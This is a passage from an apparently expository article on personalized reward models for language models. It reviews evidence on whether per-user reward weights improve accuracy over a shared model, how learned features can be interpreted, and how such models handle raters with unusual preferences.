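Accounting for uncertainty reduced the calibration error on PRISM from 0.084 for the shared model to 0.027. VRF doesn't use its uncertainty to choose questions. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) is closer to the original Bayesian method because it infers a distribution over a few reward weights from comparisons. It then uses the average weights to blend several language models, each fine-tuned for one of the rewards, so adding a person doesn't require training a new model.

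### Is the improvement personal?

Eldagla and colleagues tested this directly by splitting each person's weights into two parts,

w_user = w̄ + δ_user,

where everyone shares w̄ and δ_user is the personal difference. Setting every δ_user to zero shows how much the personal part contributes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same split for generating images, so that people who give few answers can benefit from what others prefer.

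The main test used 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, who had typically judged 225 pairs each. The full model was about three percentage points more accurate than the existing reward model it was built on. Removing the personal part changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, which is within the noise. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 or 250 pairs made no difference. For 60 new people, fitting personal weights to five answers was 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared weights, and even 50 answers gave no improvement. The personal part gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

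The method finds personal differences when they are strong enough. In an artificial dataset where pairs of users often wanted opposite things, personal weights predicted 91% of answers, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of answers per person.

This is the strongest evidence against assuming that a few weights will capture real people's tastes. People may still disagree, but inconsistently or in ways that depend on the topic. The frozen reward model may also have discarded information about how people differ, because its developers trained it to predict one reward for everyone. VRF retrains its whole network and beats the shared model on PRISM by 1.4 points. But its main tests don't include a variant that gives everyone the same weights, so that gain may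 not come from personalization either.

### Reading the features

Learned features have no names, so Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest along each main direction of variation and asked how they differed. GPT-4's labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". The labels closely matched the traits the researchers had used to create the data, but real preferences may not separate into such clear traits.

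Different features and weights can also produce the same reward, so comparisons alone can't determine which set of features is right. Suppose the two features are length and formality, and someone has weights (2, 0). Replacing the features with their sum and difference, and the weights with (1, 1), gives exactly the same reward for every answer. The person still cares only about length, but the new weights make this hard to see. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only complete reward directions such as φ·w̄.

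Even that was difficult. They compared the shared direction with directions for eleven named concepts, derived from contrasting texts written by a language model. Using a different language model to write the texts moved the concept directions by more than the alignments being measured.

### People who don't fit

A weighted sum can represent complicated preferences because each feature can be a complicated function of the prompt and the answer. For example, "short for emails, long for proofs" can be a single feature. With each rater's own reward as a feature, m features can describe any m raters exactly. The method assumes that far fewer features than raters are enough. The simulated users in the RFM and PersonalLLM experiments had rewards that were weighted sums of 13 or 10 quantities, so those tests couldn't show whether the assumption holds for real people.

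LoRe also requires weights to be non-negative, so with one feature it can't represent two people who want opposite things. On Eldagla and colleagues' artificial data, LoRe with one feature was right 51% of the time, while their own method, which allows negative weights, was right 89%. LoRe needed a second feature to match that accuracy.

Training also puts people with unusual tastes at a disadvantage, because features that suit the majority reduce the average error most. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to raters whose preferences are hard to predict, and trains the starting weights so that a few steps of adjustment work well for each rater. It reports better accuracy and more consistent results across users than earlier methods.

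Barreto and colleagues tested a milder mismatch by drawing the raters and the new users from groups with different proportions of likes and dislikes. RFM's accuracy fell, but the shared model's fell much more. But every new user cared about the same 13 properties as the raters. If a new person cares about something that no rater's answers reflected, φ may not contain it. Fitting will then put weight on whichever learned feature happens to vary with it, as with the braking passenger.
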